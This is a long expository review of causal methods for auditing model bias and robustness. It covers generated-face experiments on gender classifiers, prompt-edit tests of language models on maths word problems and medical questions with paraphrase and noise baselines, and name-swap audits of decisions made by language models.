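Results on DomainBed have improved greatly since 2020, mainly with models pretrained on images from the web. *Is Large-scale Pretraining the Secret to Good Domain Generalization?* examines whether the specialised methods have improved or only the pretrained models they use. It finds that success depends heavily on how well the pretrained model already matched an image with the name of its class, and that leading methods struggled where the match was poor. *Domain-Aware Pruning* (2026) cites work by Mayilvahanan and colleagues that attributes much of the apparent success of large models to test-like images in their training data. A sketch or cartoon may not be a new environment for a model trained on such images.

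*On Data Scaling in Tabular ML* (Rubachev, Lazarev and Babenko, 2026) varied the amount of training data from 10,000 to around ten million examples on eight real tabular tasks, most of them with natural shifts over time. Up to about a million examples, more data mostly improved accuracy on both original and shifted data. Beyond that, when neural networks were tuned on data like the training set, more data still improved accuracy on the original data but reduced it on shifted data in several tasks, including weather forecasting and flight delays. Tuning on data from a later period, closer to the test period, generally prevented this. On the same task, the two accuracies can therefore rise together ("accuracy on the line") with small training sets but move in opposite directions with large ones, so an audit that uses only small training sets may miss the problem.

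They also tested TabPFN 3.5, a pretrained model that takes the training table as part of its input instead of learning new weights for each task. To make the shift stronger, they gave it flight records from March to December 2020, during the pandemic, and tested it on flights in 2024. Adding some flights from 2023 to its input improved the predictions considerably, but accuracy on the 2024 flights still declined as the number of pandemic flights grew.

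## Generated face images that vary one attribute at a time

Spawrious used an image generator to control which background each breed of dog appeared on. A generator can also produce two pictures of what looks like the same person with different hair or skin. Researchers have used such pictures to study why software misclassifies people's gender in photographs, and their findings partly contradict earlier results from real photographs.

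### Error rates on real photographs

In *Gender Shades*, Buolamwini and Gebru (2018) tested three commercial gender classifiers on the Pilot Parliaments Benchmark, which they built from official photographs of 1,270 members of parliament in Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Finland, Iceland and Sweden. A dermatologist rated each person's skin type on a six-point scale. The table gives error rates in percent, measured in 2017, for the darker and lighter halves of the scale.

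| Classifier | Darker-skinned women | Darker-skinned men | Lighter-skinned women | Lighter-skinned men |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Microsoft | 20.8 | 6.0 | 1.7 | 0.0 |
| Face++ | 34.5 | 0.7 | 6.0 | 0.8 |
| IBM | 34.7 | 12.0 | 7.1 | 0.3 |

These numbers are out of date. *Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People* (2026) reports that the vendors updated their systems after the audit and substantially reduced the gaps. In *Demographic and Linguistic Bias Evaluation in Omnimodal Language Models* (2026), four recent models classified gender with 95 to 99 percent accuracy and did about equally well on men and women.

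The African photographs tended to be of lower quality, so *Gender Shades* also reports results for South Africa alone, where the resolution was comparable to that of the European photographs. All of Microsoft's errors there were on darker-skinned women, so photograph quality did not fully explain the gap. Buolamwini and Gebru warned that skin tone might not fully explain it either, because darker skin may be correlated with facial shapes, or ways of presenting gender, that were rare in the training data.

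### Editing the skin in real photographs

Muthukumar, Pedapati and colleagues (2018), in *Understanding Unequal Gender Classification Accuracy from Face Images*, tested the role of skin by collecting 1,204 similar parliamentary photographs and changing only the brightness of the skin. A later version of IBM's classifier correctly classified 82.5 percent of the darker-skinned women and 98.5 percent of the lighter-skinned women. Of 212 darker-skinned women, it classified 5 correctly only after one lightening technique and 9 only after another, so lightening closed at most about 4 points of the 16-point gap.

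They concluded that skin type by itself has a minimal effect, which is fair given how small the gap is, but the effect may not be zero. With the more realistic technique, lightening the skin moved the average score slightly towards "female", and the 95 percent confidence interval excluded zero.

Most of the misclassified women had short hair. The next table gives the classifier's accuracy on women in percent.

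| | Short hair | Long hair |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Darker skin | 75 | 92 |
| Lighter skin | 90 | 99.5 |

In these photographs, 72 percent of the darker-skinned women had short hair, compared with 46 percent of the lighter-skinned women. Hair length therefore accounts for some of the gap, but not all of it, because a gap of 15 points remains among short-haired women and 7.5 points among long-haired women.

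Muthukumar and colleagues also trained classifiers on faces cropped to exclude the hair. One of these correctly classified 66 percent of darker-skinned women and 81 percent of lighter-skinned women. A gap can evidently arise without hair, but this doesn't show that IBM's classifier ignored hair when it was visible. Testing that would have required changing only a person's hair, which the researchers considered too difficult with the tools of the time.

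### How to build a transect

Balakrishnan, Xiong and colleagues (2020), in *Towards causal benchmarking of bias in face analysis algorithms*, solved this problem by generating the faces. They arrange matched faces in grids, called transects, in which each axis varies one attribute. The generator, StyleGAN2, turns a list of numbers (a latent vector) into a face image, and a small change in the numbers changes the face slightly. The method has six steps.

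1. Generate 5,000 random faces and have people rate their gender, skin colour, hair length, age, facial hair, makeup and smile.
2. For each attribute, fit a linear model that predicts the rating from the latent vector. Its weights give a direction in which that attribute changes.
3. Correct each direction so that moving along it leaves the predicted values of the other attributes alone.
4. Start from a random face, move it to a neutral point on the chosen attributes, and take steps in each direction. Balakrishnan and colleagues made 1,000 grids of eight faces, covering both genders, light and dark skin, and short and medium-length hair.
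5. Have people rate the new faces, and use their ratings instead of the values the generator was meant to produce.
6. Fit a regression that predicts the classifier's errors from all the rated attributes, to adjust for any that changed unintentionally.

The third step matters because attributes overlap in the latent space. Suppose the space has two dimensions, the hair direction is (1, 0) and the gender direction is (0.6, 0.8). Moving by (1, 0) changes the hair score by 1 but also changes the gender score by 0.6. Moving by (1, −0.75) still changes the hair score by 1 but leaves the gender score unchanged, because 0.6 × 1 − 0.8 × 0.75 = 0. Without this correction, shortening the hair also made the faces look more masculine.

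The regression in the last step is

log odds of an error = β₀ + Σⱼ βⱼxⱼ

where each xⱼ is 1 if the face has a certain attribute, such as a beard, and 0 otherwise. Balakrishnan and colleagues state when βⱼ measures a causal effect. The linear form must fit reasonably well, the regression must include every relevant attribute, and it must leave out anything that attribute j itself affects. The whole procedure took about 520,000 ratings, which an online crowd supplied in roughly ten hours.

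### The contradiction

They trained one classifier on celebrity photographs (CelebA) and another on a more balanced collection (FairFace). When they tested both on their own copy of the parliamentary photographs, the classifiers did worst on darker-skinned women, as the commercial systems had.

The results were different for the transects, which contained 5,335 images after the removal of unrealistic or ambiguous faces and those of children and teenagers. Both classifiers still made more errors on women than on men, and more on women with shorter hair, but skin colour made no consistent difference among faces of the same gender and hair length. In the regression, facial hair, gender, makeup, hair length and age all had significant effects, while skin colour had a negligible one.

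Balakrishnan and colleagues think the two methods disagree because hair length, skin colour and gender are correlated in the parliamentary photographs. They report that almost no lighter-skinned women in those photographs have short hair. Muthukumar and colleagues report that 46 percent do, so the two teams must have defined "short" very differently. *Gendered Differences in Face Recognition Accuracy* (2021) also names hairstyle as a main cause of errors on women, in gender classification and in recognising individuals.

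The diagnosis affects which training images a developer would add. The parliamentary results suggest adding darker-skinned women, whereas Balakrishnan and colleagues recommend adding short-haired women and long-haired men of all races, as well as children. However, their experiment changed only the test images, and they did not retrain a classifier to compare the two remedies.

### How both results can be right

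Hair length can produce a gap just as the mix of blood test results did in the hospital example. Suppose a classifier makes more errors on short-haired women, whatever their skin colour, and short hair is more common among the darker-skinned women in one country's parliament. An experiment that edits only skin colour would correctly find that it has no effect on the errors. But the classifier would still make more errors on the darker-skinned women in that parliament, and someone deciding whether to use it there needs to know this.

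The experiment holds hair fixed and measures a direct effect of skin colour. If the protected attribute is race instead, hairstyle may be a mediator, or even part of what race is, as some critics of causal fairness would argue. Holding hairstyle fixed then removes some of the disadvantage the audit was meant to detect. Buolamwini and Gebru's remark about ways of presenting gender already allowed for this kind of explanation.

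Balakrishnan and colleagues found that age and gender affect errors jointly. When attributes interact in this way, the average effect of one depends on how common the others are, so their claim that experimental measurements, unlike observational ones, hold across populations is only partly true.

### A smaller effect of skin tone

Thong, Joniak and Xiang (2023) used a similar method in *Beyond Skin Tone* and found that skin tone affected gender classification. They reconstructed 30,000 celebrity photographs with a newer generator, StyleGAN3, and made the skin of every face lighter or darker. The table gives the percentage accuracy of four gender classifiers. "Unchanged" refers to the reconstructed faces with their original skin tone, so errors in reconstruction do not count as effects of skin tone.

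| Classifier | Women, unchanged | Women, darker | Men, unchanged | Men, lighter |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AWS | 99.7 | 98.8 | 94.8 | 90.7 |
| Azure | 99.8 | 99.1 | 95.8 | 92.6 |
| Clarifai | 95.3 | 93.0 | 85.9 | 80.1 |
| FairFace | 99.5 | 98.2 | 92.9 | 87.6 |

All four classifiers were more likely to classify a face as female when its skin was lighter. Darkening the skin therefore reduced accuracy on women but improved it on men. A regression with a single coefficient for skin colour, like that of Balakrishnan and colleagues, partly averages out these opposite effects. Their comparisons within each gender avoid this problem, but the eight combinations of gender, hair and skin averaged only about 670 faces each, so a change of one or two points would be hard to distinguish from chance.

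Thong and colleagues scored the edited faces against the original gender labels, so some of the effect may come from edits that made men look more feminine to people too. Taken together with the slight shift in IBM's scores, though, their results make a small effect of skin tone more plausible than none. For women, it has the same direction as the gap in *Gender Shades*, but at 0.7 to 2.3 points it is far too small to produce gaps of 20 points or more. (The classifiers are also later ones.)

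They also found that making the skin redder lowered Azure's accuracy on unsmiling faces from 81 to 70 percent, because Azure classified more of them as smiling. A comparison of light and dark skin would not show this effect.

### Recognising the same person

Face recognition systems decide whether two pictures show the same person, but generated faces have no true identity to check the answer against. Liang, Perona and Balakrishnan (2023), in *Benchmarking Algorithmic Bias in Face Recognition*, used people's judgements instead. They generated six matched faces (Black, East Asian and White, male and female) from each of 100 random ones, then varied each matched face's pose, lighting, age and expression. They paired the resulting images to get 12,000 pairs meant to show the same person and 36,000 meant to show different people of the same race and gender.

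Nine people judged each pair of faces on a five-point scale from "likely same" to "likely different". Liang and colleagues dropped the two highest and two lowest scores and averaged the other five. These judgments and the ratings of individual faces came to 555,000 annotations.

They tested three publicly available recognition models, counting both missed matches and false matches. All three made the fewest errors on White faces. One did especially badly on Black women when the pose changed, and all three did worst on Black men when age changed. Differences between men and women were less consistent. Pose and expression affected the models more than lighting and age did.

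A racial gap remained after the researchers matched pose, lighting, age and expression. This is compatible with the result for skin colour in gender classification, because the task is different and changing the race of a generated face alters its features as well as its skin. A more serious worry is that the generator might produce Black faces that resemble each other more than White ones do, which would cause false matches that aren't due to the model. The human judgements are evidence against this, because they showed no statistical difference between groups. However, people are often worse at telling apart faces from groups other than their own, and Liang and colleagues could not ensure that their annotators came from different parts of the world.

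### Later benchmarks and newer generators

*Social perception of faces in a vision-language model* (Hausladen, Knott and colleagues, 2024) reused these faces under the name CausalFace. It tested CLIP, a model that scores how well a caption fits an image, with captions such as "a photo of a friendly person". Smiling changed the scores more than age did, and lighting changed them about as much as age. Faces of Black women received the most extreme scores, and their perceived competence fell steeply with age. These patterns were far less clear in two collections of real photographs. Observational data therefore obscured a bias here, whereas they seem to have exaggerated the role of skin color in gender classification.

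In *GANDiff-FR*, Reaj, Fahad and colleagues (2025) combined two kinds of generator to vary pose, lighting and expression in 10,000 faces. They attribute 42 percent of the remaining bias in face recognition to lighting but don't explain how they estimated that share, so I would not rely on it.

Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Social Bias in Vision-Language Models with Face-Only Counterfactuals from Real Photos*, went back to editing real photographs, using a Gemini image model. They made ten versions of each of 48 pictures of people at work, one for each combination of five races and two genders, changing the face but keeping the clothes, pose and background. They asked five models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, to compare or assess the people shown.

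The models favoured men when choosing who earned more, and women when choosing whom they would feel more comfortable approaching. Changing only the face could also change the salary a model recommended for someone with the same biography. These differences were largest for chief executives, and their direction varied between models and occupations.

Chen and colleagues also compared Gemini's answers on the edited photographs with its answers on an earlier, uncontrolled set. They measured how far each group's answers departed from the overall pattern. For Black people, the departure in estimated salary fell from 19.4 on the uncontrolled photographs to 3.9 on the edited ones, but the departure in estimated education rose from 2.5 to 4.9. Context can therefore mask a difference as well as inflate one, although the two sets of photographs may differ in other ways. Edits to the face can also change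 its apparent age or expression, so Chen and colleagues describe their results as disparities under one editing procedure, not as a strict causal decomposition.

### What generators change by accident

Generators learn correlations from their training images, so changing one attribute can change another. When Balakrishnan and colleagues lengthened a man's hair, StyleGAN2 often added a beard, which probably explains why longer hair did not raise the error rate for men. They had ratings of facial hair and could adjust for it, but they noticed only after collecting the ratings that changing a darker-skinned face from male to female tended to add earrings. A classifier could use the earrings as a clue and do unusually well on darker-skinned women, which would hide a real effect of skin tone.

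Newer generators don't necessarily remove such problems. Thong and colleagues found that 66.3 percent of the faces in a common training set had light skin, compared with 66.5 percent of faces from StyleGAN3 and 65.3 percent of those from a diffusion model, a newer type of generator, trained on the same set. The choice of generator can also affect test results. *Aesthetics as Structural Harm* (2026) tested three gender classifiers on faces from two versions of the generator Stable Diffusion. With the newer version, accuracy improved for some combinations of classifier and facial attribute and worsened for others.

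Hausladen and colleagues found that CausalFace gave similar values to real photographs on six summary measures of CLIP's behaviour, which is some evidence that generated faces can stand in for real ones. But even when the averages are similar, a model may respond differently to a particular edit than to the corresponding difference between real people, and artefacts too faint for people to notice can affect a classifier.

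The labels also differ between the two kinds of study. Buolamwini and Gebru determined gender from names and titles as well as appearance. The transects use the gender that annotators perceived, and Balakrishnan and colleagues removed the faces they found ambiguous. If a short-haired woman looks male to both the annotators and the classifier, the classifier is correct according to the transect labels but wrong according to the parliamentary benchmark. The transect labels could therefore conceal an effect of skin colour if people make the same mistake more often about darker-skinned women. Hausladen and colleagues cite a study in which children in the United States were slower and less accurate at recognising the gender of Black women.

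## Measuring what one edit to a prompt does

Editing a word in a prompt seems like a cleaner experiment than editing a generated face, because the investigator can see every change in the text. Lengthening the hair in a generated face could also add a beard. Arithmetic word problems suit this kind of test especially well, since anyone can work out whether an edit should change the answer.

### Wanted and unwanted effects

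Stolfo, Jin and colleagues (2022), in *A Causal Framework to Quantify the Robustness of Mathematical Reasoning*, split each problem into parts. If Mark has 12 trees and plants 13 more, the operands are 12 and 13, the operation is addition, and everything else in the story is surface wording. Their causal graph has these arrows:

- story → operation
- story → surface wording
- operation → correct answer
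- operands → correct answer
- correct answer → model's answer
- surface wording → model's answer (unwanted)
- operands → model's answer (unwanted)

The first unwanted arrow exists if a model answers differently because the story is about T-shirts instead of trees. The second exists if the model responds to particular numbers in themselves, perhaps because some are more common in its training data.

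To measure these effects, one edits the problem and records whether the model's most probable answer changes. Let P be the model's distribution over answers before the edit and P′ the distribution after it, and let δ(P, P′) be 1 if the most probable answer differs and 0 otherwise. For the operands N and the correct answer G,

- Total effect = E[δ(P, P′)], with new operands drawn from P(N)
- Direct effect = E[δ(P, P′)], with new operands drawn from P(N | G)

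Changing the operands without changing the correct answer measures their direct effect. Similarly, replacing the story with one that uses the same operation measures the direct effect of the wording, while replacing it with one that uses a different operation measures the story's total effect.

| Effect | First problem | Second problem | Correct answers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Operands, total | 87 candies shared by 29 friends | 35 candies shared by 5 friends | 3 and 7 |
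| Operands, direct | 13 buildings with 10 classrooms each | 65 buildings with 2 classrooms each | 130 and 130 |
| Wording, direct | 6 cases of 17 T-shirts | 17 friends on a ride that costs 6 tickets | 102 and 102 |
| Story, total | Sean has 23 whistles, 6 more than Charles | Jovana has 23 pounds of shells and adds 6 | 17 and 29 |

An ideal model has total effects close to 1 (it is sensitive) and direct effects of 0 (it is robust). Neither measure is very informative alone, because a model that always answers 7 also has no direct effects, and one that guesses at random also has large total effects. In both of these models, the total and direct effects are about equal.

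Changing the operation always means changing some of the words too, and in the last row the whistles have become shells. Stolfo and colleagues therefore compare that row with the one above it to see how much more often the answer changes when the operation also changes.

### Results from the GPT-3 era

They tested thirteen models, from GPT-2 to the GPT-3 version text-davinci-003, on 437 story templates with two operands. The smallest models barely reacted to any edit. GPT-J and the larger GPT-NeoX reacted more, but they changed their answers almost as often when the correct answer stayed the same as when it changed. Text-davinci-003 did much better, changing its prediction in only 17 percent of cases when the operands were new but the correct answer was the same.

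With three operands, that figure rose to 87 percent. Part of this is inaccuracy, since a model that gets two versions of a problem wrong will often give two different wrong answers. The models also had to give the result as the next word, without writing out any intermediate steps. These results come from language models tested in 2022 and are weak evidence about models that reason step by step.

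### Newer models on altered problems

Most later work alters problems from GSM8K, a set of about 8,500 grade-school word problems. The best-known example is GSM-Symbolic (Mirzadeh et al., 2024), which turns 100 of the problems into templates and fills each with 50 new combinations of names and numbers. Across 25 models, accuracy was lower on the new versions, and Mirzadeh and colleagues concluded that the models lacked genuine reasoning ability. *Multilingual GSM-Symbolic* (2026) still cites the benchmark as evidence that changing names and numbers significantly reduces performance.

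Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, repeated the test on 20 of the open models. A model that mishandles a question will probably fail most of its 50 versions, so those versions are not independent evidence. They therefore used a regression that gives each question its own difficulty, and only 8 of the 20 models then showed a statistically significant change. Chance alone would produce about one, and a test based on 100 questions can miss a small drop. So the claim that every model is affected looks wrong, but some of these models did have a problem.

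They also found that the new versions contain larger numbers than the originals, although Mirzadeh and colleagues had reported no significant increase. Once the regression accounted for the size of the numbers, the change was no longer significant for four of the eight models. A model that makes mistakes on longer multiplications is weak at arithmetic, which is different from having memorised the original questions. All 20 models have fewer than 30 billion parameters, and none is recent.

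*RE-IMAGINE* (Xu, Lawrence and colleagues, 2025) is a similar benchmark that uses a program to edit the problems. It converts each problem to Python code, alters the code, runs it to get the new correct answer, and translates the alteration back into English. Most models solved about 95 percent of the original GSM8K problems, but nearly all of them lost around 10 percentage points when only the numbers changed. Adding irrelevant information lowered accuracy less, especially for larger models. The hardest versions added a statement that revised something earlier in the problem, such as how many eggs go into a batch of muffins.

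The unfamiliar format of the revised problems seems to be part of what made them difficult, because most models improved considerably when the prompt contained worked examples of both original and revised problems. Longer solutions do not explain the difficulty, since models did worse on revised problems with three steps than on original ones with seven. Nor do invalid problems, since a manual check found at most 7 percent of any type to be faulty. OpenAI's o1, the first of its reasoning models, was affected least.

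In *Better Think Thrice*, Lin, Xu and colleagues (2026) have the model make the edit itself. The model answers a question, changes the question and answers the new version, then undoes the change and answers again. For most of the small open models they tested on GSM8K, accuracy was higher than the rate at which the first and last answers agreed, which they take as a sign of memorisation. However, mistakes in making or undoing the change would produce the same gap, and a model could get a perfect agreement score by copying its first answer.

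In *MathRobust-LV* (2025), all the models tested still did worse on GSM-Symbolic than on GSM8K. *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations* (Golsefid, 2026) gives a more detailed comparison, using 4,473 variants of the same 100 problems. The table shows accuracy in percent, weighted so that larger edits count for more.

| Version of the problem | o4-mini | Gemini 2.5 Flash | GPT-4o mini |
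| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original | 98.0 | 94.3 | 89.3 |
| Paraphrased | 96.5 | 91.7 | 86.7 |
| Irrelevant sentences added | 96.6 | 94.7 | 68.3 |
| Padded with inessential detail | 99.0 | 93.4 | 64.8 |
| Conflicting instructions added | 87.1 | 74.0 | 69.2 |

Irrelevant material badly affected GPT-4o mini, a model from 2024, but barely affected the two newer models. The newer models did worst when an edit gave the problem an impossible premise. All three models flagged the premise in only 7 to 8 percent of cases and otherwise gave a numerical answer. Stolfo and colleagues call this failure to respond to a change that matters a lack of sensitivity, and a test that used only harmless edits would have missed it.

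In a related test, *Fragile Thoughts* (2026) gave models partly finished solutions with missing or superfluous steps, and three later models, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash, all scored between 98 and 100 percent. This test edits the solution rather than the problem, so it is not a direct retest of GSM-Symbolic. Still, severe failures under small edits occur mostly in older or smaller models, and grade-school problems are now too easy to separate the best models.

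### Every edit is a compound treatment

GSM-Symbolic was meant to change only which numbers appear, but it also made them larger. Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) argue in *Compared to What?* that every edit test has a similar problem. A prompt can only convey a fact such as a patient's gender through words, and there are many ways to word it. An edit could change the pronouns, replace "male" with "female", or do both. Each option changes the text as well as the fact, so it is what epidemiologists call a compound treatment. If the options affect the model differently, "the effect of the patient's gender" has no single value.

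Yang and colleagues' main example uses MedQA, a set of multiple-choice questions from medical exams. They kept 919 questions about diagnosis in which gender should not matter, and swapped all the gendered words. An 8-billion-parameter version of the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 changed its answer to 14.9 percent of the questions. When they left gender alone and paraphrased one sentence instead, the model changed 14.1 percent of its answers. The difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.27), but an auditor who saw only the first result could easily report it as gender bias.

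A 70-billion-parameter version gave a different result. It changed 7.4 percent of its answers after the gender swap (about 68) and 6.0 percent after the paraphrase (about 55), a statistically significant difference (p = 0.038). The larger model changed its answers less often overall, but only it showed a detectable effect of gender. An effect of gender can therefore remain after accounting for the paraphrase baseline, though in both models most of the raw flip rate was not specific to gender.

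### A matched paraphrase and a paired test

Yang and colleagues propose a remedy with three parts.

1. **Match the paraphrase to the edit.** They count the share of tokens (words or pieces of words) that the edit changes, and ask GPT-5.2 for a paraphrase that changes about the same share. In one vignette the gender swap altered a single token out of 58, so the paraphrase did too, turning a "somewhat" intense ache into a "fairly" intense one.
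2. **Measure the change in each item's probabilities.** They compare the model's full distribution over answers before and after each edit.
3. **Test the difference item by item.** For each prompt they subtract the change caused by the paraphrase from the change caused by the edit, and test whether the average difference is above zero.

Paraphrases need to match the edit in size because larger paraphrases change more answers. On a medical question about whether a patient could manage at home, Llama 3.1 8B changed 6 percent of its answers when paraphrases altered 5 percent of the tokens, and 14 percent when they altered 60 percent. An auditor could otherwise make almost any edit look harmless by comparing it with a heavy enough paraphrase.

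The second part uses the Jensen–Shannon divergence. If P is the distribution of answers before the edit, Q the one after it, and M the average of the two,

JSD(P, Q) = ½ KL(P‖M) + ½ KL(Q‖M), where KL(P‖M) = Σₖ P(k) log₂ [P(k)/M(k)]

This measure is 0 when the distributions are identical and 1 when they do not overlap. The table shows why it can differ from the flip rate on a yes-or-no question.

| Chance of "yes" before | Chance of "yes" after | Does the more likely answer flip? | JSD |
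| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.95 | 0.85 | No | 0.021 |
| 0.51 | 0.49 | Yes | 0.0003 |

The flip rate counts the trivial shift but not the other one, which is about 70 times as large by this measure. In simulations based on real model outputs, Yang and colleagues found that per-item divergences detected moderate effects, while flip rates barely did better than chance. The gap was widest when a model gave the same answer to almost every question.

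The definition of a flip also matters. *Fragile Reasoning* (2026), which swaps names or number formats in 677 GSM8K problems, counts a flip only when the model gets the original right and the altered version wrong. A model that fails on a random tenth of the wordings of each problem would flip on 0.9 × 0.1 = 9 percent of the pairs, even though its accuracy is the same on both versions.

A strict baseline could hide every real effect, so Yang and colleagues tested theirs by swapping the patient's gender and asking the two Llama 3.1 models whether the patient was male. The answers flipped in 87 percent of cases for the 8B model and 96 percent for the 70B model, far above the paraphrase baseline. Making the patient one year older had almost no effect on the answers.

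### Medical triage reconsidered

They then returned to MedPerturb, a dataset of 100 clinical vignettes whose creators had reported that gender and writing style influenced language models more than they influenced human experts. The models decide whether the patient can manage at home, whether the patient should visit a clinic, and whether the patient needs resources such as lab tests. One edit swaps the patient's gender, another removes it, a third makes the patient sound uncertain, and a fourth makes the language more colourful.

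Three questions, four edits, five measures of change and two Llama models gave 120 tests. Only five were significant after correction for the number of tests, and none of those involved gender. All five came from colourful language and the smaller model. There is less evidence here than 120 tests would suggest, because the five measures were applied to the same answers. The tests cover 24 combinations of model, edit and question, and colourful language made a detectable difference in two of them.

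Even those two are slightly doubtful. Colourful language typically changed about half the tokens, and GPT-5.2 could not always write a paraphrase that changed as many without altering the meaning. When the paraphrase changed fewer tokens, it was too weak a baseline and made the edit look worse. This doesn't affect the finding about gender, because the gender edits were small and almost always had a well-matched paraphrase. But 100 vignettes may be too few to detect a modest effect of gender.

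### A small effect with a consistent direction

The number and size of changes don't show their direction. Changing the gender changed 137 MedQA answers. Those changes could have favoured men as often as women, or nearly all of them could have gone against women. The paraphrase changed a similar number of answers, but there is no reason to expect those changes to favour either gender. Two edits can therefore have the same flip rate even when only one has a biased effect.

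Suppose, for example, that rewording a prompt shifts the log-odds of an answer up or down at random, with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 3. Swapping the gender does the same but also subtracts 0.5 every time. The average squared shift is 9 for the rewording and 9.25 for the swap, a difference that would be hard to detect. The average shift is 0 for the rewording and −0.5 for the swap. Over 4,472 prompts, the standard error of that average is about 0.045, so the bias would be easy to detect.

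Yang and colleagues found something very like this in short professional biographies. They took 4,472 biographies of professors and nurses from a dataset called Bias-in-Bios, swapped the gendered words, and asked two Qwen3 models to name the profession. Their regression is

Δᵢ = β dᵢ + εᵢ

where Δᵢ is the difference in the log-odds of "professor" between the swapped biography and its paraphrase, and dᵢ is +1 if the swap made the person female and −1 if it made the person male. For the 32B model, β was about −0.5, with a p-value far below 10⁻²⁰.

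If a model gave "professor" a 50 percent chance, changing the person to a woman would lower it to about 38 percent, a shift of about half a unit in log-odds. But the model was undecided on hardly any biographies, and the log-odds had a standard deviation of 15 to 20. The bias therefore has almost no practical effect on this task: the swap flipped only 0.7 percentage points more answers than the paraphrase did. The same shift could matter a good deal where the evidence is finely balanced, as it often is when an employer chooses among similar candidates.

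The null result for MedPerturb comes from tests of whether gender edits changed the answers more than paraphrases did, not whether they pushed patients towards or away from care. The reanalysis of DiscrimEval, a benchmark of yes-or-no decisions about people, also tested the size of changes and not their direction. In Llama 3.1 70B, changing a person's race from white to Black raised the log-odds of "yes" by 1.00 on average. Neither this nor any of 13 other changes of identity exceeded the paraphrase baseline, but a directional test might have given a different result.

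### Randomness between identical runs

A language model usually picks each word at random from a probability distribution, so it can answer the same prompt differently each time. The rate of disagreement between repeated runs is therefore a second baseline, the noise floor, and it can be surprisingly high. If a model answers "yes" to a yes-or-no question 70 percent of the time, two independent runs of the same prompt will disagree in 2 × 0.7 × 0.3 = 42 percent of cases. If an edit lowers the chance of "yes" to 60 percent, runs of the original and edited prompts will disagree in only 46 percent of cases.

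Reusing the same random draws for both prompts can reduce this noise. In the example, identical prompts would then always get the same answer, and the edited prompt would change the answer in 10 percent of cases. Beckers (2025), in *Large Language Models as Nondeterministic Causal Models*, disputes that this is what a counterfactual about a language model means. Beckers argues that the model is random, so what it would have answered to another prompt is any answer it might give when run on that prompt. Reusing the draws adds a preference for outputs close to the original one, which can help when comparing models but hinders a search for small edits that change the output. Reusing them also requires access to the sampling process, which users of most commercial models don't have.

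To measure the noise floor for MedPerturb, Yang and colleagues ran every prompt ten times at a temperature of 0.7, which allows moderate randomness. Even without an edit, two batches of ten answers can differ. For example, six "yes" answers in one batch and four in the other give a divergence of 0.03. To estimate the difference expected by chance, they pooled the 20 answers to the original and edited prompts, split them at random into two groups, and repeated the split 10,000 times.

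On the question about managing at home, swapping the gender produced a divergence of about 0.02 in both Llama models. The divergence was significant for the 70B model but not for the 8B model, whose noise floor was more than twice as high. A fixed threshold, such as counting any divergence above 0.01 as bias, would have given the same result for both models.

Of the 24 combinations, 14 exceeded the noise floor, including the gender swap on two questions for the larger model. Only 2 of those 14 also exceeded the paraphrase baseline. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that some of the other 12 may have failed because the paraphrase test is more demanding and uses different statistics. The noise floor also tests only whether the edit had any effect, while the paraphrase baseline tests whether it had more effect than an ordinary change of wording. Setting the temperature to zero removes most of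 the variation between repeated runs but none of the variation caused by rewording.

### Choosing a baseline

A paraphrase is a fair baseline only if it preserves the meaning. Yang and colleagues doubt that any rewording of a clinical vignette is guaranteed to do this, since small changes can affect how severe a symptom seems or how reliable the patient sounds. For example, they replace "somewhat" with "fairly", which arguably makes the ache sound a little worse. A model whose output changes may be responding appropriately to the difference in meaning. The paraphrase baseline is then too high, and a real effect of gender has to be larger than it should be to be detected.

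*Large Reasoning Models Are (Not Yet) Multilingual Latent Reasoners* (2026) gave paraphrased maths problems to Gemini 2.5 Flash to confirm that the answer stayed the same. No such check exists for a triage decision on which doctors might disagree. *Robust Reasoning Benchmark* (2026) avoids ambiguous rewording by altering the text with fixed rules. According to Golsefid, those alterations include ciphers and reversed text, which keep the meaning but make the problem much harder to read, so they would be a poor match for a swapped pronoun.

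Yang and colleagues also tried a baseline that needs no paraphrase, in which they added a sentence saying that a family member came to the appointment. Colourful language changed answers about managing at home more often than this baseline did, by 26 percentage points in the smaller model and 10 points in the larger one. The difference comes at least partly from length, because the added sentence changes far fewer tokens than the colourful rewrite. The added sentence may also be relevant to the answer, since a patient with a relative at hand may well be safer at home. The effect of the gender edits was not significant against either baseline, which makes that result more credible than if it had held against only one.

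The right comparison also depends on the question. A researcher who claims that a model treats women differently needs the paraphrase baseline, preferably with a test of direction. A hospital may care more about the raw percentage of diagnoses that change. If 14 percent change when somebody rewords a sentence, the model is unreliable for men and women alike, even if gender is not the cause.

Another option is to change the gender in several ways, for example with pronouns alone, a stated gender, and a title such as "Mr" or "Ms". If the answers move in the same direction each time, the particular words are unlikely to be responsible. This doesn't require a neutral paraphrase, but it takes more runs, and the versions may still share something other than gender.

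## Name and identity swaps in audits of language models

Auditors often test whether a language model discriminates by changing only the applicant's name in an application. Labour economists developed this method, the correspondence experiment, to study human employers. Researchers have since used it on models that screen job applicants, assess loans and recommend pain treatment, and have often found bias in opposite directions.

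### From employers to language models

Bertrand and Mullainathan (2004) sent fictitious CVs to employers who had advertised jobs in Boston and Chicago. Some CVs had distinctively White names, such as Emily and Greg, and others had distinctively Black names, such as Lakisha and Jamal. CVs with White names received about 50 percent more callbacks, a gap of 3.2 percentage points. Kline, Rose and Walters (2022) sent about 83,000 applications to large US companies and found a gap of 2.1 percentage points.

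An employer might notice the same CV arriving twice under different names, so these experiments compare averages over many similar CVs. A language model can judge an identical application under every name. If xᵢ is everything in the i-th application except the name, s₁ and s₀ are two names, and Y is the model's decision, the audit measures

(1/n) Σᵢ [Y(xᵢ, s₁) − Y(xᵢ, s₀)]

No confounder can explain this difference, because the auditor chose the name and the rest of the application is the same in both terms. But the difference is the effect of a name, not of race. Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026) point out in *Before a Human Reads the Name* that a name also suggests education, income and citizenship. *Bias in the Tails* (2026), which uses a pool of 320 first names, therefore treats its race and gender labels as shorthand for what the names signal. Like Greiner and Rubin's definition,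 measuring the effect of a name avoids having to imagine a change of race but leaves out earlier disadvantage.

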